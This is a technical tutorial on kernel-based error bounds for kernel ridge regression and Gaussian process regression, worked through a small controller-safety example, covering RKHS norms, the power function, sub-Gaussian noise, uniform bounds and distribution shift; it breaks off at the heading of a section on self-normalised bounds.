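# Kernel-based error bounds for learned predictors and their use in cautious decisions under distribution shift

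## The prediction problem, the two kernel methods and distribution shift

A kernel-based error bound is a formula for how far a learned prediction can lie from the true value at a given input. It applies to two closely related regression methods, which estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements. Kernel ridge regression looks for a smooth function that fits the measurements well. Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian method that geostatisticians call kriging. Both methods give a number with each prediction that is small near the data and large far from them. Engineers rely on that number where a wrong prediction can do harm, for instance when software tunes a robot or a heating system by trying out settings on the real machine.

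A computed error bound is guaranteed to hold only under assumptions about the noise and the unknown function. Anyone who judges a safety claim has to know these assumptions, because a change in operating conditions can make them false without changing the formula.

### The task

An unknown function f assigns a value f(x) to every input x. An experimenter measures it at n inputs and records

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ,  i = 1, …, n,

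where the noise εᵢ has mean zero. A learning method turns the n pairs into a predictor μ, and a decision follows from μ(x). The two directions of error do not cost the same. If f(x) is a safety margin, an underestimate wastes some performance, while an overestimate may break the machine or injure somebody. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the problem its usual form: an algorithm may try only inputs at which f lies above a fixed threshold, and it has to respect this while it is still learning.

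Heating is one example. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) used a Siemens simulator to tune the two gains that set how strongly a radiator valve reacts to a deviation from the desired temperature. The safety constraints limited overshoot, warm-up time and valve movement. One trial takes about a day, so data are scarce. The outcome also depends on the outdoor temperature, which the controller can measure but not change.

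A smaller example has the same parts. A controller has one setting x with safety margin f(x), and x is safe if f(x) ≥ 0. Engineers have measured the margin twice, getting y = 1.2 at x = 0 and y = 0.9 at x = 1. The noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R = 0.1, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation 0.1. The engineers accept a probability of δ = 0.01 that their error bound fails. They must decide whether the controller may use x = 0.5, between the measurements, or x = 3, well outside them.

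### Kernels, the RKHS and its norm

Without some assumption about f, the two measurements don't constrain f(0.5) at all. The 2025 paper *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* notes that nobody can estimate the worst-case model error for an arbitrary function, but that one can if the function belongs to a certain space of functions and a bound on its size in that space is known. A kernel defines that space.

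A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The example uses the squared-exponential kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Not every similarity score qualifies. For any choice of inputs the kernel matrix K, with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.

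Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show how such a kernel generates its own space of functions. With the second argument held at a point z, the squared-exponential kernel is a bump centred at z. All weighted sums of such bumps, f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, zᵢ), together with the limits of these sums, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The norm of a finite sum is

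‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of f with the bump centred at x is f(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x). The example assumes the norm bound ‖f‖ ≤ B = 2. Since k(x, x) = 1, f must lie between −2 and 2 even before any measurement.

The norm grows with both the size and the roughness of a function. Among functions that equal 1 at both x = 0 and x = 0.2, the smallest norm is 1.01. A function that drops from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 0.2 has a norm of at least 7.1, so the assumption B = 2 excludes it, although its values at those two points are no larger in magnitude. The kernel determines how much roughness increases the norm. Every function in the squared-exponential RKHS is infinitely differentiable, whereas the RKHS of the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|) also contains functions with kinks. Choosing a kernel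 therefore makes an assumption about f, and choosing B adds another.

### Two methods, one predictor

Kernel ridge regression picks the function g in the RKHS that minimises

Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖g‖²,

where the ridge parameter λ > 0 sets the price of complexity. The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but the answer has only n unknowns. Split g into a weighted sum of the bumps centred at the data and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every xᵢ, so it cannot improve the fit, and it adds to the norm. The minimiser has no such remainder and has the form Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ). Putting this form into the objective and setting the derivative to zero gives α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Write k(x) for the vector of similarities between x and the n data points. The prediction is then

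μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y = h(x)ᵀy, with h(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The weight vector h(x) holds the weights that turn the measurements into the prediction at x.

Gaussian process regression starts from a probability model. It treats the unknown function as a random function F whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with mean zero and covariance k(x, x′), and it treats the noise as normal with variance λ. The measurements then have covariance matrix K + λI, and their covariances with F(x) form the vector k(x). The standard rule for conditioning one normal variable on others gives F(x) the mean k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, which is the ridge predictor again, and the variance

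σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

So the two methods make identical predictions whenever the ridge parameter equals the assumed noise variance, a result that Kanagawa and colleagues trace to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. Authors write this constant differently. Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared errors in the ridge objective, so λ becomes nλ in their notation. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) write it as ϱ² in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*.

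The example uses λ = 0.01. At x = 0.5 both similarities are 0.7788, and by symmetry both weights are 0.7788 / (1.01 + 0.3679) = 0.565. The prediction is 0.565 × (1.2 + 0.9) = 1.19. The posterior variance is 1 − 2 × 0.7788 × 0.565 = 0.12, so σ = 0.35. The same steps at other inputs give:

| x | weights h(x) | prediction μ(x) | σ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99, 0.00 | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.57, 0.57 | 1.19 | 0.35 |
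| 1 | 0.00, 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The prediction at x = 3 is close to zero only because both weights nearly vanish there. It is a default value and carries almost no evidence about f(3). The formula for σ(x) contains no y, so σ(x) depends on where the experimenter measured but not on the measured values. Very surprising readings at 0 and 1 would have produced the same last column.

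### What is random: the Bayesian and the frequentist reading

In the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed and the function is random. Given the two measurements, F(0.5) is normal with mean 1.19 and standard deviation 0.35, and a 95% credible interval runs from 0.51 to 1.86. In the frequentist reading, f is one fixed function and only the noise is random. Each new round of measurements would give a new interval, and a 95% guarantee means that at least 95% of these intervals would contain f(0.5). *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that credible intervals do not in general have this property and typically acquire it only in the limit of large data sets.

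The gap appears even when f satisfies every assumption of the example. Suppose the true function is f(x) = −2 exp(−(x − 3)²), a downward bump at x = 3. Its norm is exactly 2, so B = 2 holds. The function is almost flat near 0 and 1, and measurements there are close to zero whatever the noise. The 95% credible interval at x = 3 is then about −1.96 to 1.96, which misses the true value of −2 practically every time. The coverage is 95% when averaged over all the functions that the Gaussian process could have produced, but that average does not guarantee 95% coverage for this particular machine.

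Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, measured how far the actual coverage of these intervals can fall below the nominal level in routine use. In each of 100 runs, they simulated noisy measurements of the same function, fitted a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel, and chose the kernel's length scale by maximum likelihood. With 100 measurements, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in 98 runs at x = 0.75, 84 runs at x = 0.25 and 1 run at the function's peak. With 1,000 measurements, the counts were 97, 57 and 0, and the average interval width fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

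The failure is partly due to the kernel. The simulated function has a sharp peak and is rougher than anything in the squared-exponential RKHS, so it has no finite norm there, and a frequentist bound with this kernel would have had no valid B either. Hadji and Szábo also prove that, in a closely related model, slightly widened intervals cover the truth for very smooth (analytic) functions. The advantage of the frequentist route is that its user has to state a kernel and a B, which a critic can then dispute.

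The two readings also make different assumptions about f. When the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, a random draw F lies outside it with probability one. The squared norm computed from the values of F at n points averages n, so it grows without limit as points are added. Kanagawa and colleagues consider the conflict milder than it sounds, because under suitable conditions F lies in a slightly larger RKHS. Still, one cannot obtain B by drawing functions from the Gaussian process and measuring their norms.

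A safety claim usually concerns one physical system with a fixed, unknown f. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, describe how control engineers use the frequentist statement. The engineers derive from the data a set of functions that contains the true one with high probability. They then design a controller that works for every function in the set, so it works on the real system with at least that probability. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) likewise describes a fixed, unknown function as often more appropriate for learning-based control than a random one. A manufacturer that ships controllers to thousands of buildings, and has good grounds for a prior over buildings, might reasonably care about the average, but the occupants of one building would want a guarantee that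 holds for theirs.

### Pointwise and uniform bounds

An error bound is a function η(x) that limits |f(x) − μ(x)|. It can hold in two strengths:

pointwise: for every x, P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

uniform: P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − δ

The pointwise statement applies to an input chosen before anyone saw the data. A controller instead computes the bound at many inputs and picks one where the result looks favourable, so it tends to pick inputs where noise has pushed the prediction too high. If 100 statements each held with probability 0.99 and failed independently, all of them would hold together with probability 0.37. Errors at neighbouring inputs tend to occur together, so the real probability is higher, but a pointwise bound doesn't show how much higher. For this reason, Teutsch and colleagues treat uniformity over inputs as crucial in safety-critical uses, and they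 criticise two otherwise attractive recent bounds for lacking it.

Algorithms that keep learning recompute μ and η after each measurement, so the bound has to hold after every measurement as well as at every input. A controller that learns once from a fixed data set doesn't need the bound to hold at multiple times, so its bound can be somewhat tighter.

### New inputs and changed functions

The usual evidence for a learned model is its average error on test data, which is informative only while new inputs resemble the test inputs. Under covariate shift, where the inputs met in use differ from those in training while f stays the same, the average error may be of little use. A uniform bound does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it remains valid throughout the domain on which its assumptions hold. Its width varies with the input. In the example, σ rises from 0.35 at x = 0.5 to almost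 1 at x = 3.

The shift often comes from the environment. Fiducioso and colleagues treat the outdoor temperature as a context c, the part of the input that the controller does not choose, and multiply a kernel for the gains by a kernel for the temperature. Two trials then count as similar only if both their gains and their temperatures are similar. Suppose the kernels have the example's squared-exponential form and every trial so far used the same gains at the same mild temperature. If the temperature then changes by twice its kernel's length scale, σ for those gains is at least 0.9998, however many trials there were.

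The error bound does not cover changes in f itself. Fiducioso and colleagues note that buildings have different thermal parameters, so f changes when a controller is moved to another building, even at the same gains and temperature. Suppose that, after the two measurements in the example, wear lowers the safety margin by 1 at every setting. The prediction at x = 0.5 remains 1.19 and σ remains 0.35, because nothing in their formulas has changed. The bound still applies only to the old f, and only new measurements can reveal the change.

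Whether a change counts as covariate shift or as a change in f depends partly on which variables the modeller includes in x. Fiducioso and colleagues left out sunshine, the number of people in the room and open windows because they are hard or expensive to measure, and modelled their joint effect as zero-mean noise. That is reasonable if somebody opens a window now and then, but a window left open all winter shifts every measurement in the same direction, which for the controller amounts to a new f.

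### Conservative decisions

A conservative decision relies on the worst value that the bound allows. Most bounds have the form η(x) = βσ(x) with a scaling factor β, and the rule for the example is then to use a setting only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0,

and otherwise to take a fallback, an action known to be safe without the learned model. A controller that trusted the bare prediction would accept x = 3, where μ is 0.01 and there is practically no information. The conservative rule accepts x = 3 only if β is at most 0.01, and no serious bound has so small a factor.

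Fiedler and colleagues point out that control performance typically degrades as the set of possible functions grows, and that if the set is too large, there may be no controller that reaches the goal. Practitioners have therefore often replaced the theoretical β with a smaller constant they chose themselves, which may work well but loses the guarantee. For example, the conservative rule accepts the setting x = 0.5 as long as β does not exceed 3.43, so a hand-picked β of 2 or 3 would lead it to accept that setting. Whether such a value is justified depends on B, R, δ and the positions of the two measurements.

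## How far the prediction can be wrong without noise

Suppose for now that both readings in the example are exact, so f(0) = 1.2 and f(1) = 0.9. Infinitely many functions pass through these two points, but the norm bound B = 2 excludes those that stray far from the prediction. The noise-free bound gives a numerical limit on the prediction's error at every input. Its derivation uses a little linear algebra and one inequality, without any probability, and the bounds for noisy readings build on it.

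### From the reproducing property to B·P(x)

Take any prediction at x that is a weighted sum of exact readings, Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ). By the reproducing property, f(x) and each f(xᵢ) are inner products of f with bumps. Inner products are linear, so the whole error becomes a single inner product:

f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ) = ⟨f, r⟩, with r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ).

The function r is what remains of the bump at x after one subtracts a weighted sum of the bumps at the data. It contains nothing unknown, since it depends only on the inputs, the kernel and the weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now separates the unknown factor from the known one:

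|f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖r‖ ≤ B‖r‖, where ‖r‖² = k(x, x) − 2wᵀk(x) + wᵀKw.

This holds for any weights, sensible or not. The best weights are those that make ‖r‖ smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = K⁻¹k(x), which are the ridge weights at λ = 0, and the smallest value of ‖r‖ is the power function

P(x) = √( k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x) ).

Write s for the resulting predictor, s(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. It passes through every reading and goes by the name of interpolant. The noise-free bound is then

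|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ B·P(x).

For a fixed x, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is tight. Kanagawa and colleagues show that P(x) equals the largest error at x over all functions with norm at most 1. The function r, scaled to norm 1, attains this error. It is zero at every data point, so the interpolant predicts zero everywhere, while r(x) = P(x)² and ‖r‖ = P(x) before scaling. A smaller bound at x requires knowing more about f than its norm, such as the readings.

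In the example, both weights at x = 0.5 are 0.7788 / (1 + 0.3679) = 0.569. This gives P(0.5)² = 1 − 2 × 0.7788 × 0.569 = 0.113 and P(0.5) = 0.34, so the error is at most 0.67. The interpolant predicts 1.20, so f(0.5) must lie between 0.52 and 1.87. If the readings were exact, the controller could use this setting. At x = 3, the power function is 0.9998 and the prediction is 0.01, with an error bound of 2.00, which is practically no better than the range that the norm alone allows.

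At λ = 0, P(x) is also the posterior standard deviation of the Gaussian process. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) describes the posterior variance as an average-case error in the Bayesian view and a worst-case error in the kernel view. A 95% credible interval would multiply P(x) by 1.96 and the worst-case bound multiplies it by B, so the two nearly coincide in this example only because B = 2. If the engineers could justify only B = 5, the worst-case bound would be 2.5 times as wide and the credible interval would not change.

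### The power function in approximation theory

The bound comes from approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple functions can replace complicated ones. In that field, kernel interpolation is called "radial basis function" interpolation. *On Local RBF Approximation* (2009) credits Wu and Schaback (1993) with using the power function for pointwise errors. Luh (2018), in *On Wu and Schaback's Error Bound*, calls the power function by an older name, the Kriging function, and defines it as a minimum over weights, much as above. Luh compares the resulting bound with another widely used one by Madych and Nelson, and guesses that people use Wu and Schaback's about five times as often because it is easier to understand and apply.

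Luh also argues that the original proof contains serious mistakes. Most of them concern bounds on the derivatives of f, and Luh still accepts the bound on f itself for squared-exponential kernels. The dispute does not affect the derivation above, because the disputed steps all use Fourier transforms and the derivation uses none.

Wu and Schaback also worked out how fast P(x) falls as data accumulate. The rate depends on the fill distance h, the radius of the largest hole in the data around x. For a kernel of finite smoothness s on d-dimensional inputs, Kanagawa and colleagues prove that P(x)² is at most a constant times h^(2s−d) once h is small enough. For the squared-exponential kernel, they cite a bound of the form exp(−c/h), which falls faster than any power of h. They warn against always choosing the smoothest kernel, however. A smoother kernel admits fewer functions, so the faster-shrinking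 bound may apply to a class that does not contain f. The kernel matrix also becomes nearly singular when data points lie close together, which amplifies rounding errors.

Papers in this literature define "power function" differently, so anyone reusing a formula should check which definition it uses. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) uses the term for P(x)². *Kernel-based Learning for Safe Control of Discrete-Time Unknown Systems under Incomplete Observations* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the posterior standard deviation with λ > 0, which is larger than P(x) and does not fall to zero at the data points.

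### Why it does not matter where x comes from

The derivation assumes no probability distribution over inputs, and the measured inputs need not be random or independent of one another. It assumes only that ‖f‖ ≤ B, which gives the inequality at every x at once, however little x resembles the training inputs. The inequality still holds if x depends on the weather, if an adversary chooses x, or if a controller chooses x because s(x) looked favourable there. With exact readings nothing is random, so the distinction between pointwise and uniform bounds does not arise.

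Under covariate shift, a controller can therefore compute the new size of the bound before it acts, because P(x) needs no reading at x.

Dropping the assumption about inputs leaves the bound entirely dependent on the assumption that f has RKHS norm at most B. *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) notes that in numerical integration, when the function lies outside the RKHS, the worst-case error is still well defined but may be unrelated to the actual error. The same is true of prediction, since P(x), like σ(x), has the same value whether f has norm 1, norm 100 or no finite norm. Later sections discuss how one might justify B.

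### A tighter bound that uses the readings

The bound B·P(x) ignores the measured values. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove a sharper version that includes them:

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√( B² − ‖s‖² ), with ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

They describe the bound as known but not widely disseminated. The squared norm of any function that passes through the readings is ‖s‖² plus the squared norm of its difference from s. Since the total can be at most B², the squared norm of that difference is at most B² − ‖s‖², which limits how far the function can differ from s elsewhere.

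The proof makes this exact. Fix an x where nobody has measured, and imagine adding the unknown value f(x) to the data. The formula for inverting a matrix with one extra row and column shows that the new interpolant s₊ has squared norm

‖s₊‖² = ‖s‖² + (s(x) − f(x))² / P(x)².

The interpolant s₊ has the smallest norm of any function through its points, and f also passes through them, so ‖s₊‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ B. Solving for f(x) − s(x) gives the bound. Maddalena and colleagues also mention a shorter proof, which they find less instructive. The function f − s is zero at all the data points, so |f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)‖f − s‖. It is also orthogonal to s, so ‖f − s‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖s‖².

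Taking the two readings as exact gives ‖s‖² = 1.68. This reduces the factor from B = 2 to √(4 − 1.68) = 1.52, and the bound at x = 0.5 from 0.67 to 0.51. The bound at x = 3 also falls, from 2.00 to 1.52, although x = 3 has almost no similarity to the data. The readings give no specific information about f(3), but fitting them uses part of the norm allowed to f, which leaves less for f to differ from s anywhere. The reduction is smaller if a cautious engineer chooses a larger B. With B = 3, the factor falls only to 2.71, or by about a tenth.

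Maddalena and colleagues also prove that a new exact reading never widens the tighter interval at any x. This follows from the formula for ‖s₊‖², by which a value v at x lies in the interval exactly when some function of norm at most B passes through all the readings and through v. A new reading can rule out some of these functions but cannot add any.

A third reading at x = 2 shows the two ways the interval can shrink. The interpolant predicts 0.21 there. If the reading is exactly 0.21, s and ‖s‖² stay the same, but P(3) falls from 1.00 to 0.92, which lowers the bound at x = 3 from 1.52 to 1.40. If the reading is −0.5 instead, ‖s‖² also rises to 2.28, and the bound falls further, to 1.21. The surprising reading therefore gives a tighter bound than the expected one. That bound is valid if B is correct, but a surprising reading would also make a sensible engineer doubt B. The calculation shows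 an inconsistency only if the reading is below −1.19 or above 1.62. In that case ‖s‖² exceeds 4, the number under the square root is negative, and no function in the assumed class fits the data.

Maddalena and colleagues point out that, unlike the noise-free bound, their bound for noisy readings can widen in places as data accumulate. Since f lies in both the old and new intervals, one can still keep just their overlap.

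### With noise: an error from ignorance and an error from noise

With noisy readings, the ridge predictor μ(x) = h(x)ᵀy with λ above zero replaces the interpolant. It is still a weighted sum, so the first steps of the derivation carry over. Separate each reading into its true value and its noise:

f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x) f(xᵢ) ] − Σᵢ hᵢ(x) εᵢ.

The bracket is the error the predictor would make with exact readings, because we don't know f between and beyond the data. The last sum is the error that noise in the readings adds to the prediction through the weights.

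The argument with r works for any weights, so it bounds the bracket by B‖r‖ with h(x) in place of w. The definition of the weights, (K + λI)h(x) = k(x), gives Kh(x) = k(x) − λh(x). Inserting this into the expression for ‖r‖² leaves

‖r‖² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀh(x) − λ‖h(x)‖² = σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖²,

and the triangle inequality completes the split, which Teutsch and colleagues use as the starting point for their bounds:

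|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·√( σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖² ) + |εᵀh(x)|.

At λ = 0 and without noise, the ignorance term is again B·P(x). In general it is somewhat larger, because the ridge weights do not minimize ‖r‖. Santin, Wittwar and Haasdonk (2018), in *Greedy regularized kernel interpolation*, prove that the term never falls below B·P(x) away from the data and is at most B√λ at a measured input. It is not zero there, because the ridge penalty pulls the prediction away from the readings even when they are exact. They also show that some function reaches the worst case, so the ignorance term cannot be tightened for a fixed x.

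Rearranging the identity for ‖r‖² gives σ²(x) = ‖r‖² + λ‖h(x)‖². The first term is the square of the worst-case noise-free error per unit of norm. If the noise has variance λ, the second term is the variance of εᵀh(x), the noise that reaches the prediction. A bound of the form βσ(x) scales both sources of error by the same factor, although the noise-free error depends on B and the error from noise depends on R. Teutsch and colleagues say this mixing makes many earlier bounds unnecessarily wide.

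At x = 0.5, with λ = 0.01, the squared weights add up to 0.639, so the ignorance term is 2 × √(0.1196 − 0.01 × 0.639) = 0.67, the same as without noise to two decimals. The noise term is 0.565 × |ε₁ + ε₂|. The prediction is 1.19, so subtracting the ignorance term leaves a safety margin of 0.51. Noise could use up this margin only if |ε₁ + ε₂| were more than 0.9, which looks very unlikely because the noise scale R is 0.1. Calculating a probability that holds for every x at once requires the sub-Gaussian assumption.

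### Near the data and far from them

The two terms change in opposite directions with distance. In the table, the noise column gives R‖h(x)‖, the standard deviation of the transmitted noise if each reading has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The last column gives the fraction of σ²(x) that comes from λ‖h(x)‖².

| x | P(x) | ignorance term, at most | noise, R‖h(x)‖ | noise share of σ²(x) |
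|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.002 | below 0.01% |

At a measured input, almost all the weight falls on one reading, so the prediction contains nearly all of that reading's noise, and missing data adds little error. Teutsch and colleagues plot the same pattern for a larger data set. Where the data are dense, σ²(x) is close to λ‖h(x)‖², and in unexplored regions σ²(x) is large while λ‖h(x)‖² is small. Near existing data, more readings reduce the error from noise because the predictor can average them. Far from the data, only a measurement closer to x would help.

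The noise term is small at x = 3 only because the weights approach zero, so its size doesn't indicate a good prediction. The ignorance term also grows quickly with distance, reaching 92% of its maximum by x = 2, one unit beyond the last measurement.

As x moves further from the measured inputs, every similarity in k(x) tends to zero. The weights and the prediction also go to zero, and the bound tends to B√k(x, x), the bound given by the norm alone before any measurements. This is the construction's most useful property under covariate shift, because unfamiliar inputs cannot produce false confidence as long as the assumptions hold. The conservative rule rejects x = 3 because 0.01 − 2.00 is negative, and it does so without anyone having to foresee that the controller would be asked about that input.

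The bound of 2.00 comes from the same formula as the others, but it is still an assumption. If the engineers had called a setting safe whenever f(x) ≥ −2.5, the rule would have approved x = 3 and every other untested setting on the basis of B alone. An error in B is also hardest to notice here. For example, some function of norm 3.3 passes exactly through both readings and falls to about −3 at x = 3. It violates B = 2, but no number of measurements at 0 and 1 would show this.

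The return to the prior bound away from the data also depends on the kernel. Multiplying the squared-exponential kernel's length scale by five, with B = 2 and the same two inputs, shrinks the noise-free bound at x = 3 from 2.00 to 0.58. The RKHS of the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ contains only straight lines through the origin, so a single exact reading at x = 1 makes P(x) zero everywhere. If f is not such a line, the bound is still zero at inputs where the prediction may be wrong by any amount.

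## Adding random noise under the sub-Gaussian assumption

With exact readings, the error never exceeds B·P(x). Noisy readings add the term |εᵀh(x)|, the noise that reaches the prediction through the weights h(x), and a useful bound on this term can hold only with some probability. The size of that bound depends on the tails of the noise and, less obviously, on how the measured inputs were chosen.

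### The sub-Gaussian condition

A random variable ε is sub-Gaussian with scale R if

E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every real number s.

The right-hand side equals the left-hand side when ε is normal with mean zero and standard deviation R. The condition implies that ε has mean zero and variance at most R², and that |ε| exceeds any c > 0 with probability at most 2 exp(−c²/(2R²)).

Normal noise with standard deviation R satisfies the condition. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) point out in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* that any zero-mean noise confined to the interval from −R to R does too. Laplace and log-normal noise violate it for every R because large errors are too common. Teutsch and colleagues mention wind-power forecast errors as a practical case with heavier tails than those of normal noise. Noise with a constant offset also violates the condition, however light its tails, as in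 the case of the window left open all winter.

The sub-Gaussian constant R can be larger than the noise's standard deviation, although the two are equal for normal noise. For example, a sensor might be exact 99% of the time and otherwise off by 1 in either direction with equal probability. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the smallest R that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.31. An engineer who estimates R from 50 test readings of this sensor has a 60% chance of seeing no errors.

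### One input, chosen in advance

Suppose that the measured inputs and the query x are fixed before anyone takes a reading, and that the noise values are independent. The weights h(x) are then constants, and the expectation of a product splits into a product of expectations:

E[exp(s εᵀh(x))] = Πᵢ E[exp(s hᵢ(x) εᵢ)] ≤ exp(s²R²‖h(x)‖²/2).

So the transmitted noise is itself sub-Gaussian, with scale R‖h(x)‖. Setting the tail probability 2 exp(−c²/(2R²‖h(x)‖²)) equal to δ and solving for c gives the noise term. With probability at least 1 − δ,

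|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√( σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖² ) + R‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)).

For δ = 0.01 the last square root is 3.26. If the noise were known to be normal, 2.58 would be enough, so covering the whole sub-Gaussian class makes the factor about a quarter larger. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁶ raises the factor only to 5.39, but at that level the claim depends heavily on tails that nobody has observed.

In the example, the noise term at x = 0.5 is 0.080 × 3.26 = 0.26. With the ignorance term of 0.67, the bound is 0.93. At x = 3 the noise term is 0.007 and the bound is 2.01.

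Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, quote a more common bound under the same assumptions, (B + (R/√λ)√(2 ln(2/δ)))σ(x). At x = 0.5 it gives 1.82, almost twice as much as the bound with R‖h(x)‖. It replaces that term with Rσ(x)/√λ, which is never smaller and is far larger wherever σ(x) comes mostly from missing data rather than noise.

### From one input to every input

A controller that compares several settings needs the bound to hold at all of them simultaneously. For a list of m settings fixed in advance, replacing δ by δ/m is enough, because the failure probabilities then add up to at most δ. Covering both x = 0.5 and x = 3 raises the bound at x = 0.5 from 0.93 to 0.95, and covering a list of 1,000 settings raises it to 1.07. This method works for any finite list but not for a continuous range of settings.

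The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues handles a continuous range by taking x out of the probability statement. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |εᵀh(x)| ≤ ‖ε‖ ‖h(x)‖, and the length of the noise vector ‖ε‖ does not depend on x. A single limit on ‖ε‖ therefore serves every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all x,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x) + R‖h(x)‖√( n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

This is their Proposition 2. For the two readings in the example, the square root is 4.16, and the bound is 1.02 at x = 0.5 and 2.01 at x = 3.

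The drawback is the n under the root. The inequality allows for a noise vector that lines up exactly with the weights, so it does not account for errors that cancel. If an engineer takes n readings at the same input, ‖h(x)‖ falls roughly as 1/√n while the root grows as √n, so the noise term never drops below about R, however many readings the engineer averages.

Teutsch and colleagues keep the benefit of averaging by returning to the finite list. They lay a grid of Z points over the domain so that every input lies within a distance ζ of a grid point, and they apply the pointwise argument to the whole grid. Between grid points they use the continuity of the kernel: if k changes little over a distance ζ, so do the weights. Their Theorem 3.2(a) gives, for all x,

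|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√( σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖² ) + R‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(4Z/δ)) + Δ,

where Δ is the allowance for the gaps. If the bound must hold after every measurement as well, π²n²/6 multiplies Z. A finer grid shrinks Δ and increases Z, but Z sits inside a logarithm, so a very fine grid is affordable.

One step of the published proof needs a correction when λ is below 1. It bounds the Euclidean norm of each column of (K + λI)⁻¹ by 1, but the general bound is 1/λ. This step contributes the term √(2 ln(4n/δ))·R·n·L·ζ to Δ, where L is the kernel's Lipschitz constant, and that term needs an extra factor of 1/λ. With this correction and 150,000 grid points on [0, 3], the bound in the example is 1.16 at x = 0.5 and 2.03 at x = 3.

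With two readings, the grid has the larger factor, 5.98 against 4.16 for Fiedler and colleagues. The order reverses at 12 readings. At 1,000 readings, their factor is 34, while a grid fine enough for that much data has a factor of about 6.7.

### When past noise steers the next measurement

Noise can influence the choice of both the query input x and the measurement inputs xᵢ. A bound that holds uniformly over x accounts only for the noise's influence on the query. If a controller picks xᵢ after seeing earlier readings, the weights h(x) depend on the noise, and the expectation in the pointwise argument no longer splits into a product.

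The noise limit can fail with probability one if the controller uses earlier readings to decide where to measure next. Suppose a controller measures m times at x = 0 and the noise in those readings adds up to S. The noise in the prediction there is then S/(m + λ), and R‖h(0)‖ is R√m/(m + λ), so the noise exceeds its limit when |S|/(R√m) is greater than 3.26. For normal noise and a number m fixed in advance, that happens in about one in 900 data sets. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the ratio eventually exceeds any constant with probability one. A controller that keeps measuring at x = 0 until the ratio exceeds 3.26, and then measures only far away, produces a data set in which the noise limit at x = 0 is false.

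Nobody would program this deliberately, but a tuning routine does a milder version of it if it stops testing a setting once the average clears the safety threshold. Averages that clear the threshold by luck are kept, while those that miss it by bad luck are corrected by further tests.

Vakili and colleagues call inputs offline, or fixed, if they are independent of all the noise, and online, or adaptive, if each may depend on earlier noise. Random inputs can therefore count as fixed, and so can inputs determined by the weather. A rule that always measures where σ(x) is largest can also produce fixed inputs, because the formula for σ(x) contains no readings. Its inputs become adaptive if it re-estimates the kernel from the readings, or if it searches only among settings that earlier readings have shown to be safe, as safe tuning algorithms do.

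### The self-normalised bound

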